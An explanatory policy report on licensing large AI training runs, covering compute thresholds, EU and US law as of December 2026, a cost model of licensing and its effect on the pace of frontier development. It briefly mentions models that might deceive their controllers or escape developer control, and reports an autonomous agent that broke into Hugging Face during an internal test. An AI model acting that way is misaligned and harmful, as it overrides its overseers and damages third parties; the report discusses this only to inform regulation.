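# Would licensing large AI training runs raise or lower the risk of catastrophe?

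## What would it mean to license a large training run?

A training license is government permission that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) would need before starting a very large training run. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and doesn't include later use of the finished model. Calls for such licenses reached national politics in 2023. Supporters want them mainly because of catastrophic risk, which is the probability that people misusing AI, or an AI system acting against its makers' intent, will cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

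Most supporters expect the benefit to come from the conditions a regulator attaches to the license, such as safety tests. Some make the cruder argument that even a badly run license lowers the chance of catastrophe, because it makes large runs more expensive, slows the leading developers and keeps smaller ones from catching up. Opponents, some of whom fear catastrophe just as much, expect a license to slow the wrong developers, cause a later jump in capability, concentrate power or let less careful countries take the lead.

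### Measuring a training run

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how a developer trains one, starting with random values that leave the model unable to do anything. Thousands of specialized chips then process an enormous body of data. At each step, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. By the end of training, the model can write software and pass the bar exam.

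Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector could check this figure against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, 20,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would together complete 8 × 10^18 a second and finish that run in about 52 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same chips nearly five months.

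A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. European law uses 10^25 and American bills mostly use 10^26, so the run in the example would be above the European threshold but below the usual American one. Both thresholds are meant to cover the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the few developers that make them.

A licensing rule would count operations to identify, before training, models that might turn out to be dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, warns that a future model might help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, or deceive the people who are supposed to control it. Such abilities can appear unexpectedly, and a developer may discover them only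 after training, or after release, when the model may already have spread. Meta offered its LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its parameters on several websites.

A developer knows in advance roughly how many operations a training run will take, because it has to build or rent the chips, but it doesn't know what abilities the model will have. Anderljung and colleagues therefore treat a large compute budget as a first way to identify models that need scrutiny, not as a definition of danger. Better data and methods can produce a leading model with less computation. As this algorithmic efficiency (the capability gained from a given amount of computation) rises, dangerous models can fall below a fixed threshold.

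### The origin of the claim

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, then head of the research institute RAND, calling for a licensing regime that would take into account the amount of computation used for a model. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Democrat and a Republican, proposed a framework that included licensing for advanced models.

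Anderljung and colleagues are more guarded in their July 2023 paper. They reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other forms of regulation look inadequate. They say that requiring licenses for 2023 models might burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and they want safety standards and a flow of information to regulators first. A supporter of licensing who follows this paper would regard unnecessary burdens on developers as a defect.

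A 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned about AI catastrophe write, takes the opposite view of cost. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* bases its argument on government incompetence and politicians' debts to special interests. Its main prediction is that companies will avoid costly re-certification by presenting a new and more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

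One commenter replied that the conclusion did not follow. Even if governments only licensed large training runs, and did it clumsily, runs would cost more and development would slow, particularly if the license kept smaller companies from advancing the frontier. The commenter's example was the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which seemed so convoluted that companies would have to move money and people from building more capable models to compliance and audits, and investors would find small AI firms riskier. The commenter's reasoning applied even though the draft addressed privacy and bias rather than catastrophe.

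This report tests the claim in that reply. It is an unusual defense of a regulation because it survives almost any criticism of how officials would carry the regulation out. Others in the thread suggested ways it might fail. One objected that confining advanced AI to a few companies would guarantee a more ordinary kind of dystopia. Another worried that regulation would draw attention to AI and prompt more people to look for clever engineering tricks. Neither they nor the commenter measured how much regulation would slow AI development or improve safety, so the exchange is more useful as a statement of the disagreement than as evidence for either side.

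People who write about licensing for a living have the same disagreement. Smith, a RAND analyst who favors considering a license, warns that sprawling rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies or needlessly halt progress. The commenter sees roughly the same two effects as the benefit.

### What counts as a license

In public debate, "licensing" often refers to any government rule on large models. These rules differ in what has to happen before training begins.

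| Instrument | What the developer has to do | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter its name and details on an official list | None |
| Notification | Report a particular run or model, before or after training | None, though officials learn of it |
| Deployment approval | Obtain permission to release a finished model | None directly; the developer may train and then fail to get approval |
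| Emergency order | Stop when officials or a court find a serious danger | Can halt a run, but the government has to act first |
| Training license | Hold permission before starting a run above the threshold | Can prevent a run by refusing |
| Pause | Refrain from all runs of a given kind for a time | Prevents every run, however careful the developer |

Under a training license, a run cannot start until the regulator approves it, whereas under an emergency order it goes ahead unless the regulator acts. This is the most important difference in the table for an argument about delay, because a slow and understaffed office holds up every applicant under licensing but nobody under emergency orders.

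Smith divides the making of a frontier model into hardware, training and deployment, and points out that a government could require a license at any of these stages. In his example of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where it allows such training, and OpenAI would need one to train its model there and another before offering the finished model to customers. A simpler system could use a single license for the whole process. A government could also require permission only for release and refuse it to a developer that had trained the model carelessly, which would regulate training indirectly, without a training license in the strict sense.

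The conditions could be similar in each design. Smith names security against theft, regular tests of dangerous abilities during training and before release, and monitoring of the model in use. A regulator might also demand a documented argument, called a safety case, that the planned work keeps risk below a stated level. Outsiders would be able to check this argument.

Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons not to wait until release to regulate a model. Thieves can steal it before then. Developers use models internally and test them at small scale long before the public sees them, and some models may never go on general sale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began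 inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Deployment approval would therefore have come too late to prevent it. A training license might have prevented it, but only if the license's conditions covered the security of internal tests.

The United States already requires licenses for some customers' access to computing hardware. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop foreign companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a license where covered chips in a data center provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's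 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data center's owner begins to use them for such a customer.

The limit is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. At the useful speed assumed in the earlier example, those chips would take about ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule is meant to keep computing power from rivals and sets no safety conditions for American developers. Still, it shows that officials can base a license requirement on computing power and set the threshold far below what a frontier run needs.

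### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine the developer and require it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The developer does not need the Commission's consent before training.

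American states rely on disclosure too. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework, and it also requires reports of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. At the federal level, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

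The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the government would license independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess how developers manage risk. Developers would not need a license, but they would register, publish safety frameworks, pay for annual audits and report incidents.

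These duties grow with the size of the firm. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it deploys the model. The framework, audit and registration requirements would apply to developers with revenues above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Continuous outside assessment would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These thresholds count against the commenter's expectation that regulation will burden small companies most, although a start-up that trains frontier models may well have spent $1 billion already.

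The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other substantial modification. This limits evasion by relabeling, because a developer could not stay below the threshold by calling the last stage of training an update. The text allows officials to raise the threshold by regulation but not to lower it.

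The bill comes closest to controlling training through its emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill also counts much smaller catastrophes than the mass death or permanent loss of control at issue here. A single incident is enough if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage.

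Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been showing lawmakers a draft that uses the same figures but gives the government a narrower power, according to a Reuters summary of Politico's report that CNA carried in October 2026. Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of that size through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development or use. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a danger. Under the draft, the government would intervene in rare cases, after a finding and through a court, so developers could start ordinary training runs whenever they chose.

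Other proposals differ mainly in who has the power to intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Its thresholds are in dollars rather than operations, covering systems with more than $100 million in computing costs for training and at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing, which would seem to leave out the Hugging Face breach a few days before the bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and create a power to block unsafe models. The federal government also restricted models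 at the point of release in June 2026.

None of these bills was law at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, but the law firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

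The European and American rules now in force require information, tests and audits from domestic frontier developers, and the main federal bills would add a power to interrupt. None of them requires a domestic developer to get permission before starting a run. The commenter's claim is about a training license, which is stricter than anything either jurisdiction has adopted, so neither has a record of such a license's effects on frontier developers that could settle the claim.

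### From license to risk

This argument for licensing depends on three claims all being true: the license raises the cost of a training run, the higher cost slows development and reduces the number of developers, and a slower or smaller field is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

The cost of a license might do little to deter frontier runs, because they are already so expensive. Paying for fees, lawyers, security, tests and delays could ruin a start-up but be a minor expense for a company that spends billions on chips. If so, licensing would reduce the number of followers while barely affecting the leaders. Developers might also avoid the cost by moving to another country or to methods that stay below the threshold. Economists call this leakage, meaning that restricted activity moves beyond the rule's reach.

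The last link depends on where the danger comes from. Some of it may be a state hazard, which grows with every month that a model of a given capability exists, because each month gives criminals another chance to misuse it. Some may be a step hazard, which comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Delay does little to reduce a step hazard unless somebody uses the time to prepare, and it could increase the hazard by building up an overhang, a stock of unused chips, methods or data that allows a sudden jump in capability once the restriction ends. Having fewer developers means fewer that might be reckless, but each holds more power and has more opportunity for regulatory capture, the bending of a rule to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

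A license also affects risk through its conditions. If a regulator makes a developer guard its model against theft, or refuses a run that the developer cannot show to be safe, risk may fall even if nobody else slows down. The effects of conditions and of slowing developers down are hard to separate in practice, since strict tests take time and money, but one can occur largely without the other. A competent office that answers within days and turns away only dangerous applicants would cause little general delay and affect risk almost entirely through its conditions. An incompetent one might check nothing important and still keep every applicant waiting for six months. The commenter's argument applies most clearly to the incompetent office, where any safety from the license has to come from the delay and expense.

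## How would a license raise the cost of a training run?

A license would raise the cost of a training run in four ways. First, the developer would have to prepare an application, run the tests a regulator asks for and hire auditors, which would cost roughly the same for a large run as for a very large one. Second, the regulator may require the developer to guard the data center, monitor the model as it trains or set aside part of the budget for safety research, and these costs would grow with the run. Third, delay would cost money, because chips may stand idle while the developer waits for approval and the finished model would go on sale later. Finally, if the regulator might refuse the license, investors would want a higher return and some projects would never begin.

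All four fit into one sum:

added cost = F + sC + Dm + pL

F is the fixed cost, C is the cost of the run itself, and s is the share of C that the developer spends on meeting the license's conditions. D is the delay in months, and m is the loss per month. The chance that the regulator refuses the license is p, and L is what the developer loses if that happens. Only extra spending counts, so the license adds less to the costs of a developer that would have tested and guarded its model anyway.

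As an invented example, suppose a run costs $1,000 million. The fixed cost of licensing is $10 million, and meeting the conditions adds 3 percent of the run's cost. The regulator takes two months to decide, and each month of delay costs the developer $150 million. There is also a 5 percent chance of a refusal that would cost $200 million. The added cost is then 10 + 30 + 300 + 10, or $350 million, which is more than a third of the cost of the run. Delay accounts for $300 million of it. If the regulator decides in half a month, the total falls to $125 million. With these numbers, delay costs more than the other added costs combined once the wait passes ten days.

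Published estimates can replace some of the guesses, but they all come from related rules or from modeling, not from a training license already in force.

### Applications, tests and audits

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the fixed cost of the duties that the European Parliament wanted to place on general-purpose models, the strictest rules under negotiation at the time. It assumes that five extra staff, paid San Francisco salaries, would spend three months on internal tests of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, at a cost of €362,500. The testing time grows by a third with each tenfold increase in computation. Outside evaluators add €101,162 for the smallest model and €410,201 for the largest, which is trained with 10^26 FLOP. Documentation and quality management add €360,000 for a model of any size. The total for the largest model is about €1.4 million,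 or 0.07 percent of the investment needed to build it, compared with 1.34 percent for the smallest.

The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules and had a reason to want a low figure, but some of its assumptions raise the cost, such as the salaries and a second outside evaluation in case the model fails the first. The percentages are less reliable than the amounts in euros because they compare the cost of compliance with a total investment that includes the full price of the chips and other hardware, nearly €2 billion for the largest model, even though a developer can use the same chips for later models. *SB 53 FAQs*, a sympathetic guide written when California's SB 53 was still a bill, cites an estimate of $70 million for a run at the 10^26 threshold in mid-2024. €1.4 million is still only about 2 percent of that.

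Estimates of training cost differ for the same reason. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) puts the cost of a run at the lower European threshold of 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The $1 billion run in the example is therefore a frontier run. A fixed cost of $10 million would be a much heavier burden on a run that only just reaches the American threshold, which matters most to small firms.

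There is no good figure for the cost of complying with SB 53, California's AI safety law. *SB 53 FAQs* says the extra cost should be "minimal" for a company that already complies with similar bills in New York and Michigan. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the law requires developers to have a safety framework that includes independent assessments and protection for unreleased models. They must update the framework every year and publish a transparency report before each release. A training license would probably require more than this. A closer comparison is SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what SB 1047 would have required before training began, including safety protocols, cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have required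 annual outside audits. SB 53 focuses on deployment, so its cost is at best a lower limit for the cost of a license.

The available estimate of the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act comes from an opponent of the bill, Rinehart (2025), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, he asked several language models to read the bill, which then included regular third-party audits, and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 a year after that. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest figure comes to $562,000. Rinehart thought the bill too burdensome, but his estimate amounts to roughly one full-time employee. The method is weak, and he half concedes this by treating the wide range as a sign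 of how unpredictable the law's cost would be.

Official estimates are not much more reliable. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines the reporting rule that BIS proposed under President Biden's executive order. BIS expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Three industry groups called this far too low, and the head of a payments company told a trade publication that the rule could cost a firm up to $815,500 a year. The companies had an interest in a high figure and the agency in a low one. Rinehart also cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2018 it reviewed 200 such official estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

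*How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports that Germany's statistical office estimated the cost of compliance for a "high-risk" system at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. The Act defines that category by the system's use, in areas such as hiring or medical devices, not by the size of the training run.

Applying for a training license would involve more than these reports. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a complete scheme modeled on US aircraft certification. Before training, the developer would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop, give a timeline and show that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. The regulator might also charge for its time. *Certified Safe* notes that company fees pay for $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on medical product safety. If an AI office needed $100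 million a year, took half of it from fees and handled ten runs, each applicant would pay $5 million. Those numbers are invented, but they show how F could reach $10 million even if the paperwork costs much less.

Developers may also have to pay the fixed cost F more than once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, recommends that a certificate expire or be reviewed again when the facts behind it change. It also says there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review, and that developers may update AI systems far more often than companies in other regulated industries update their products. A developer that updates its systems often could therefore pay F several times a year.

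Establishing whether a run needs a license would also cost money. Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases where regulators and developers could dispute whether computation counts as training, such as when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, restarts a run that has crashed, or tries a technique that adds nothing. Developers would have an incentive to keep their totals below the threshold, so regulators would have an incentive to investigate, at substantial cost to both. This argument supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal to regulate large companies instead of large models, but a training license with a compute threshold would still face the problem.

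Even so, F is probably the least important term for a frontier run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes rules based on computation, expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs, because organizations with more computing power can also handle more scrutiny. The estimates above support that for paperwork, tests and audits. If F were $30 million instead of $10 million, the total in the example would rise from $350 million to $370 million.

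### Security and other conditions

The Future Society's memo estimates the cost of tests and documents but not of stronger protection against theft, which could be the most expensive condition in a license. Smith suggests regulators could require developers to train models only in secure facilities on secure hardware, control access to them, look for disloyal employees and protect the parameters within the chips.

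The cost depends on which thieves the developer has to keep out. Keeping out ordinary criminals takes good commercial security, much of which a large developer would want anyway. The most capable governments are much harder to stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets requirements for Security Level 5, which could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes what this would involve at a site that runs finished models: a purpose-built facility with strictly separated systems and hardware links that let data travel in only one direction. Training at the same level would probably need something similar, and researchers would lose time working around the barriers.

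Neither document provides a basis for setting s at 3 percent or any other figure. If s were 10 percent, the conditions would cost $100 million (sC), and s would have to be 30 percent for them to cost as much as a two-month delay, which is $300 million. A secure building may be expensive at first, but the developer can spread its cost over every model it trains there, so s could be high for the first licensed run and much lower for the fifth.

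License conditions can also delay a run. If the tests that Smith wants during training paused a five-month run for two days each month, the chips would be idle for ten days, which would cost $50 million at the example's rate. A regulator could avoid most of this delay by letting the developer test a saved copy of the model while training continues.

Because s includes only extra spending, strict conditions raise costs most for developers that had planned to do the least. A careful company's security might already meet the standard. But delay affects careful companies too if every applicant waits in the same queue.

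### What a month of waiting costs

One way to estimate the cost of idle equipment is to look at what a data center loses by opening late. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. That is about $42 million for each month of delay. If the loss grows in proportion to size, the example's $150 million a month corresponds to a data center of about 360 megawatts.

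This probably overstates the loss for a developer waiting to train, because Carnegie's data center is not yet operating, whereas the developer may have working chips that it can use to serve customers, run experiments or train models below the threshold. The developer loses only the difference in value between the planned run and the next best use of the chips. That difference could be small for a company with more customers than it can serve, and large for one that rented a cluster just for this run.

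The length of the delay depends on the regulator. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. At $150 million a month, an 11-month wait would cost $1.65 billion, more than the run itself. The wait for an AI license would probably be shorter, because most tests on an AI model take far less time than a clinical trial and the regulator would have few applications open at once. *Certified Safe* favors requiring permission before training, but it still calls the cost and time of regulation a "deep challenge" because no frontier developer's lead lasts longer than a year. Smith suggests that speed may be a regulator's most important attribute.

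A review delays a run only if it continues after the developer is otherwise ready to train. Planning a run, collecting data and waiting for chips take a long time, and the developer can apply during that period. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, officials could begin work while the developer is still planning the model. If the chips arrive in six months and the review takes five, D is zero. If the review unexpectedly takes eight, D is two. An office that always needs six months may therefore cost developers less than one that usually needs two and sometimes needs eight, because they can plan around a predictable review.

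### Is the revenue window relevant before training?

Dean Ball argues in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026) that each month of delay loses a developer a lot of money. Developers spend an enormous amount on training a frontier model, he writes, and earn back a significant fraction of it in the few months after release, before competing models catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay therefore uses up part of the short period in which the developer can recover its costs.

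Ball was writing about finished models. President Trump had signed an executive order that month creating an officially voluntary testing program, which Ball thought worked in practice as a compulsory license. The administration had withdrawn public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

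Ball also had a personal interest. He had helped shape the administration's early AI policy, and Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team there. FAI, his employer at the time, confirmed the move in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), which gave 6 July as his first day. Ball opens the essay by saying that it does not represent OpenAI's views, but OpenAI made one of the two models involved and stood to gain from faster approvals. He calls the government's fears serious, and his economic reasoning is sound regardless of his interest. But he gives no number for the "significant fraction", and developers seldom publish sales by model, so outsiders can't easily check the size of m.

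The argument is strongest when a company has a finished model and its rivals do not have to wait. Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month for six months, until competitors overtake it, and very little afterwards. If approval takes two months and the competitors keep to their schedule, the company loses two of those six months and $400 million. It has already paid for training and can do little to recover the loss.

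The cost of a delay before training depends on whether rivals must wait too. If one developer waits two months and its rivals do not, its model comes out two months late and it loses the same $400 million. But if a license delays every frontier developer by two months, the developer still has its six good months and earns the same $1,200 million, only later. If its cost of capital is about 1 percent a month, the delay costs about $24 million. It may recover some of that because its previous model also stays competitive for longer. Under these assumptions, the loss from delayed sales falls from $200 million to $12 million per month of delay, not counting the cost of idle chips.

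A wait shared by all developers would also affect release approval, so what matters is whether the delay is equal for everyone. A delay before training is also less expensive than one before release for two other reasons. The developer has less money tied up because it hasn't yet spent most of the training budget. It can also use the time to improve its data and methods and train a better model afterward, while a finished model mostly falls further behind the competition.

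Ball's argument therefore applies to the wait before training only if that wait is unequal, unexpected or too long to fit into the preparations. This could happen if the licensing office handled applications erratically or had no jurisdiction over important competitors. The argument doesn't establish that every week in a regulator's queue costs as much as a week without sales of a finished model. A low cost to each company also doesn't imply a small effect on the pace of AI, because if every company waits two months, every frontier model in the example comes out two months late.

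### The chance of refusal

When a regulator refuses a training license, the developer has not yet paid for the run. The developer loses what it spent on preparation and perhaps some of what it committed to chips, but it can rent the chips out or train something else, so L is only $200 million in the example. If the regulator instead refused to let the developer release the finished model, L could include the whole $1,000 million, and a 5 percent chance of refusal would cost $50 million on average instead of $10 million.

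*Certified Safe* notes that a developer caught breaking the rules could also face stricter, slower and more expensive reviews of its later models, which would be serious in an industry where companies depend on a steady supply of new ones. L would then include setbacks on several runs.

The 5 percent chance of refusal assumes that developers know roughly what the regulator wants. Ball's main complaint about the June 2026 restrictions was that nobody, including the administration, knew what the government wanted. He expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until there was a safety standard. This complaint, too, was about finished models, but a training license without published criteria would have the same problem. If the chance of refusal rose to 50 percent, pL in the example would be $100 million.

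At that point, an average describes the problem poorly. A large company with several projects can accept a 50% chance of failure on one of them, but a company with a single project may be unable to raise money for it. Investors who do fund it will want a higher return to compensate for the risk. An extra 2 percentage points on $1,000 million for a year would add $20 million, even if the regulator eventually granted the license. The formula omits this cost unless L or C includes it.

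It also leaves out projects that developers abandon before applying. Ball makes the related argument that nobody would spend $100 billion on a data center to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government might allow to use the best models. When uncertainty prevents an investment, no developer records the loss as a compliance cost.

The table compares the main cases. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and every case has the same fixed cost, conditions and chance of refusal as the original example.

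| Case | Fixed cost | Conditions | Delay | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months at $150 million a month | 10 | 30 | 300 | 10 | 350 |
| Half a month at the same rate | 10 | 30 | 75 | 10 | 125 |
| Two months at the Carnegie Endowment's rate for 100 megawatts | 10 | 30 | 83 | 10 | 133 |
| Two months for every frontier developer, with the chips in other use | 10 | 30 | 24 | 10 | 74 |
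| Eleven months, the FDA's median for new drugs in 2022 | 10 | 30 | 1,650 | 10 | 1,700 |

Delay is the largest cost in every case except the fourth, where all the frontier developers wait equally long and keep their chips busy. The LessWrong commenter was right that a badly run license would still raise costs, and a slow or erratic licensing office could raise them far more than a competent one. The size of the increase is uncertain by a factor of more than twenty, mainly because nobody has good public evidence on how long a regulator would take or what each month of delay would cost a developer.

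## Would those costs slow the frontier?

Anthropic could pay for most of the example licenses with less than a week's revenue. It took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which draws on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the computing spending went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

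In the main example above, the costs other than the wait added $50 million to a $1 billion run. That is 0.1 percent of OpenAI's computing budget for the year, and about 0.4 percent of what Anthropic would spend in a year on training, research and internal use at its early 2026 rate.

Suppose, though, that a developer can't raise another dollar and has to shrink the run to pay for the license. The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the developer's budget grows at that rate, it soon makes up the difference:

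lag in years = ln(1 + added share of cost) / ln 5

A license that adds 5 percent to the cost of a training run puts the developer 11 days behind. It would have to add 31 percent to set the developer back two months. The lag doesn't grow from run to run as long as the license adds the same percentage each time.

The real lag would probably be shorter, because chips limit these companies more than money does. Anthropic says in its filing that customers want more computing than it has, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and would owe about 80 percent of this even if it didn't use the capacity. A license fee might reduce orders for future chips but can't shrink a cluster the developer has already committed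 to pay for.

A compulsory wait is harder to overcome with money. A developer with spare chips could make up some of the time, since a run that takes five months on 20,000 chips would take three months on 33,000. But these companies lack spare chips, and Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

### One late model or a slower rate

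A licensing delay slows the frontier more if it recurs in every development cycle than if it happens only once. Suppose a developer produces a new model every six months and the regulator takes two months to review each run. If the next cycle can't start until the review is finished, each cycle takes eight months and the rate of new models falls by a quarter. If the review overlaps with preparation for the run, the first model is two months late and later ones follow at the old six-month interval.

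| Model | Month of arrival with no license | Month of arrival if reviews overlap with preparation | Month of arrival if each review holds up the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Fourth | 24 | 26 | 32 |
| Eighth | 48 | 50 | 64 |

A two-month review of each model would delay the eighth model by two months if the delays don't accumulate, or by sixteen if they do. The difference would matter to a company like Anthropic, which regards frequent releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing* (2026).

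Much of a developer's work could continue during a review. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the run that produces a named model as the last step after many experiments of different sizes. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public, and Epoch AI found that final runs took less than half of it at both companies, as it had earlier found for OpenAI. Experiments below the threshold would need no license, so researchers could prepare the next model while officials reviewed the current one.

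Some of the work on a new model can't overlap with work on the previous one. Developers use their newest model to generate training data for the next, and some faults appear only in a very large run. A regulator might also ask for test results from the last model before it accepts an application for the next.

The regulator's limited capacity could also reduce the number of training runs each year. If five developers each want two runs a year and the office can complete only six reviews, the industry gets six runs instead of ten, however early the developers apply. A badly run license would slow the frontier most in this way, because an understaffed office would limit the number of frontier models every year, while a predictable review of fixed length would delay the frontier only once, by a few months.

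The effect also depends on whether a developer must finalize its design before it applies for a license. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, two months of progress is equivalent to about 20 percent more computation. A developer that can revise its plans during the review can use some of that progress.

### The dispute over 1 to 2 percent

The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would add only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, had yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and he allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. That would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of training GPT-6, which he guessed would be $25 billion to $75 billion. People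 at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested raising the figure tenfold, to 1 percent. He allowed perhaps another 1 percent for future demands such as outside audits. By his account, the United States had ten times China's computing power, so American developers could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best.

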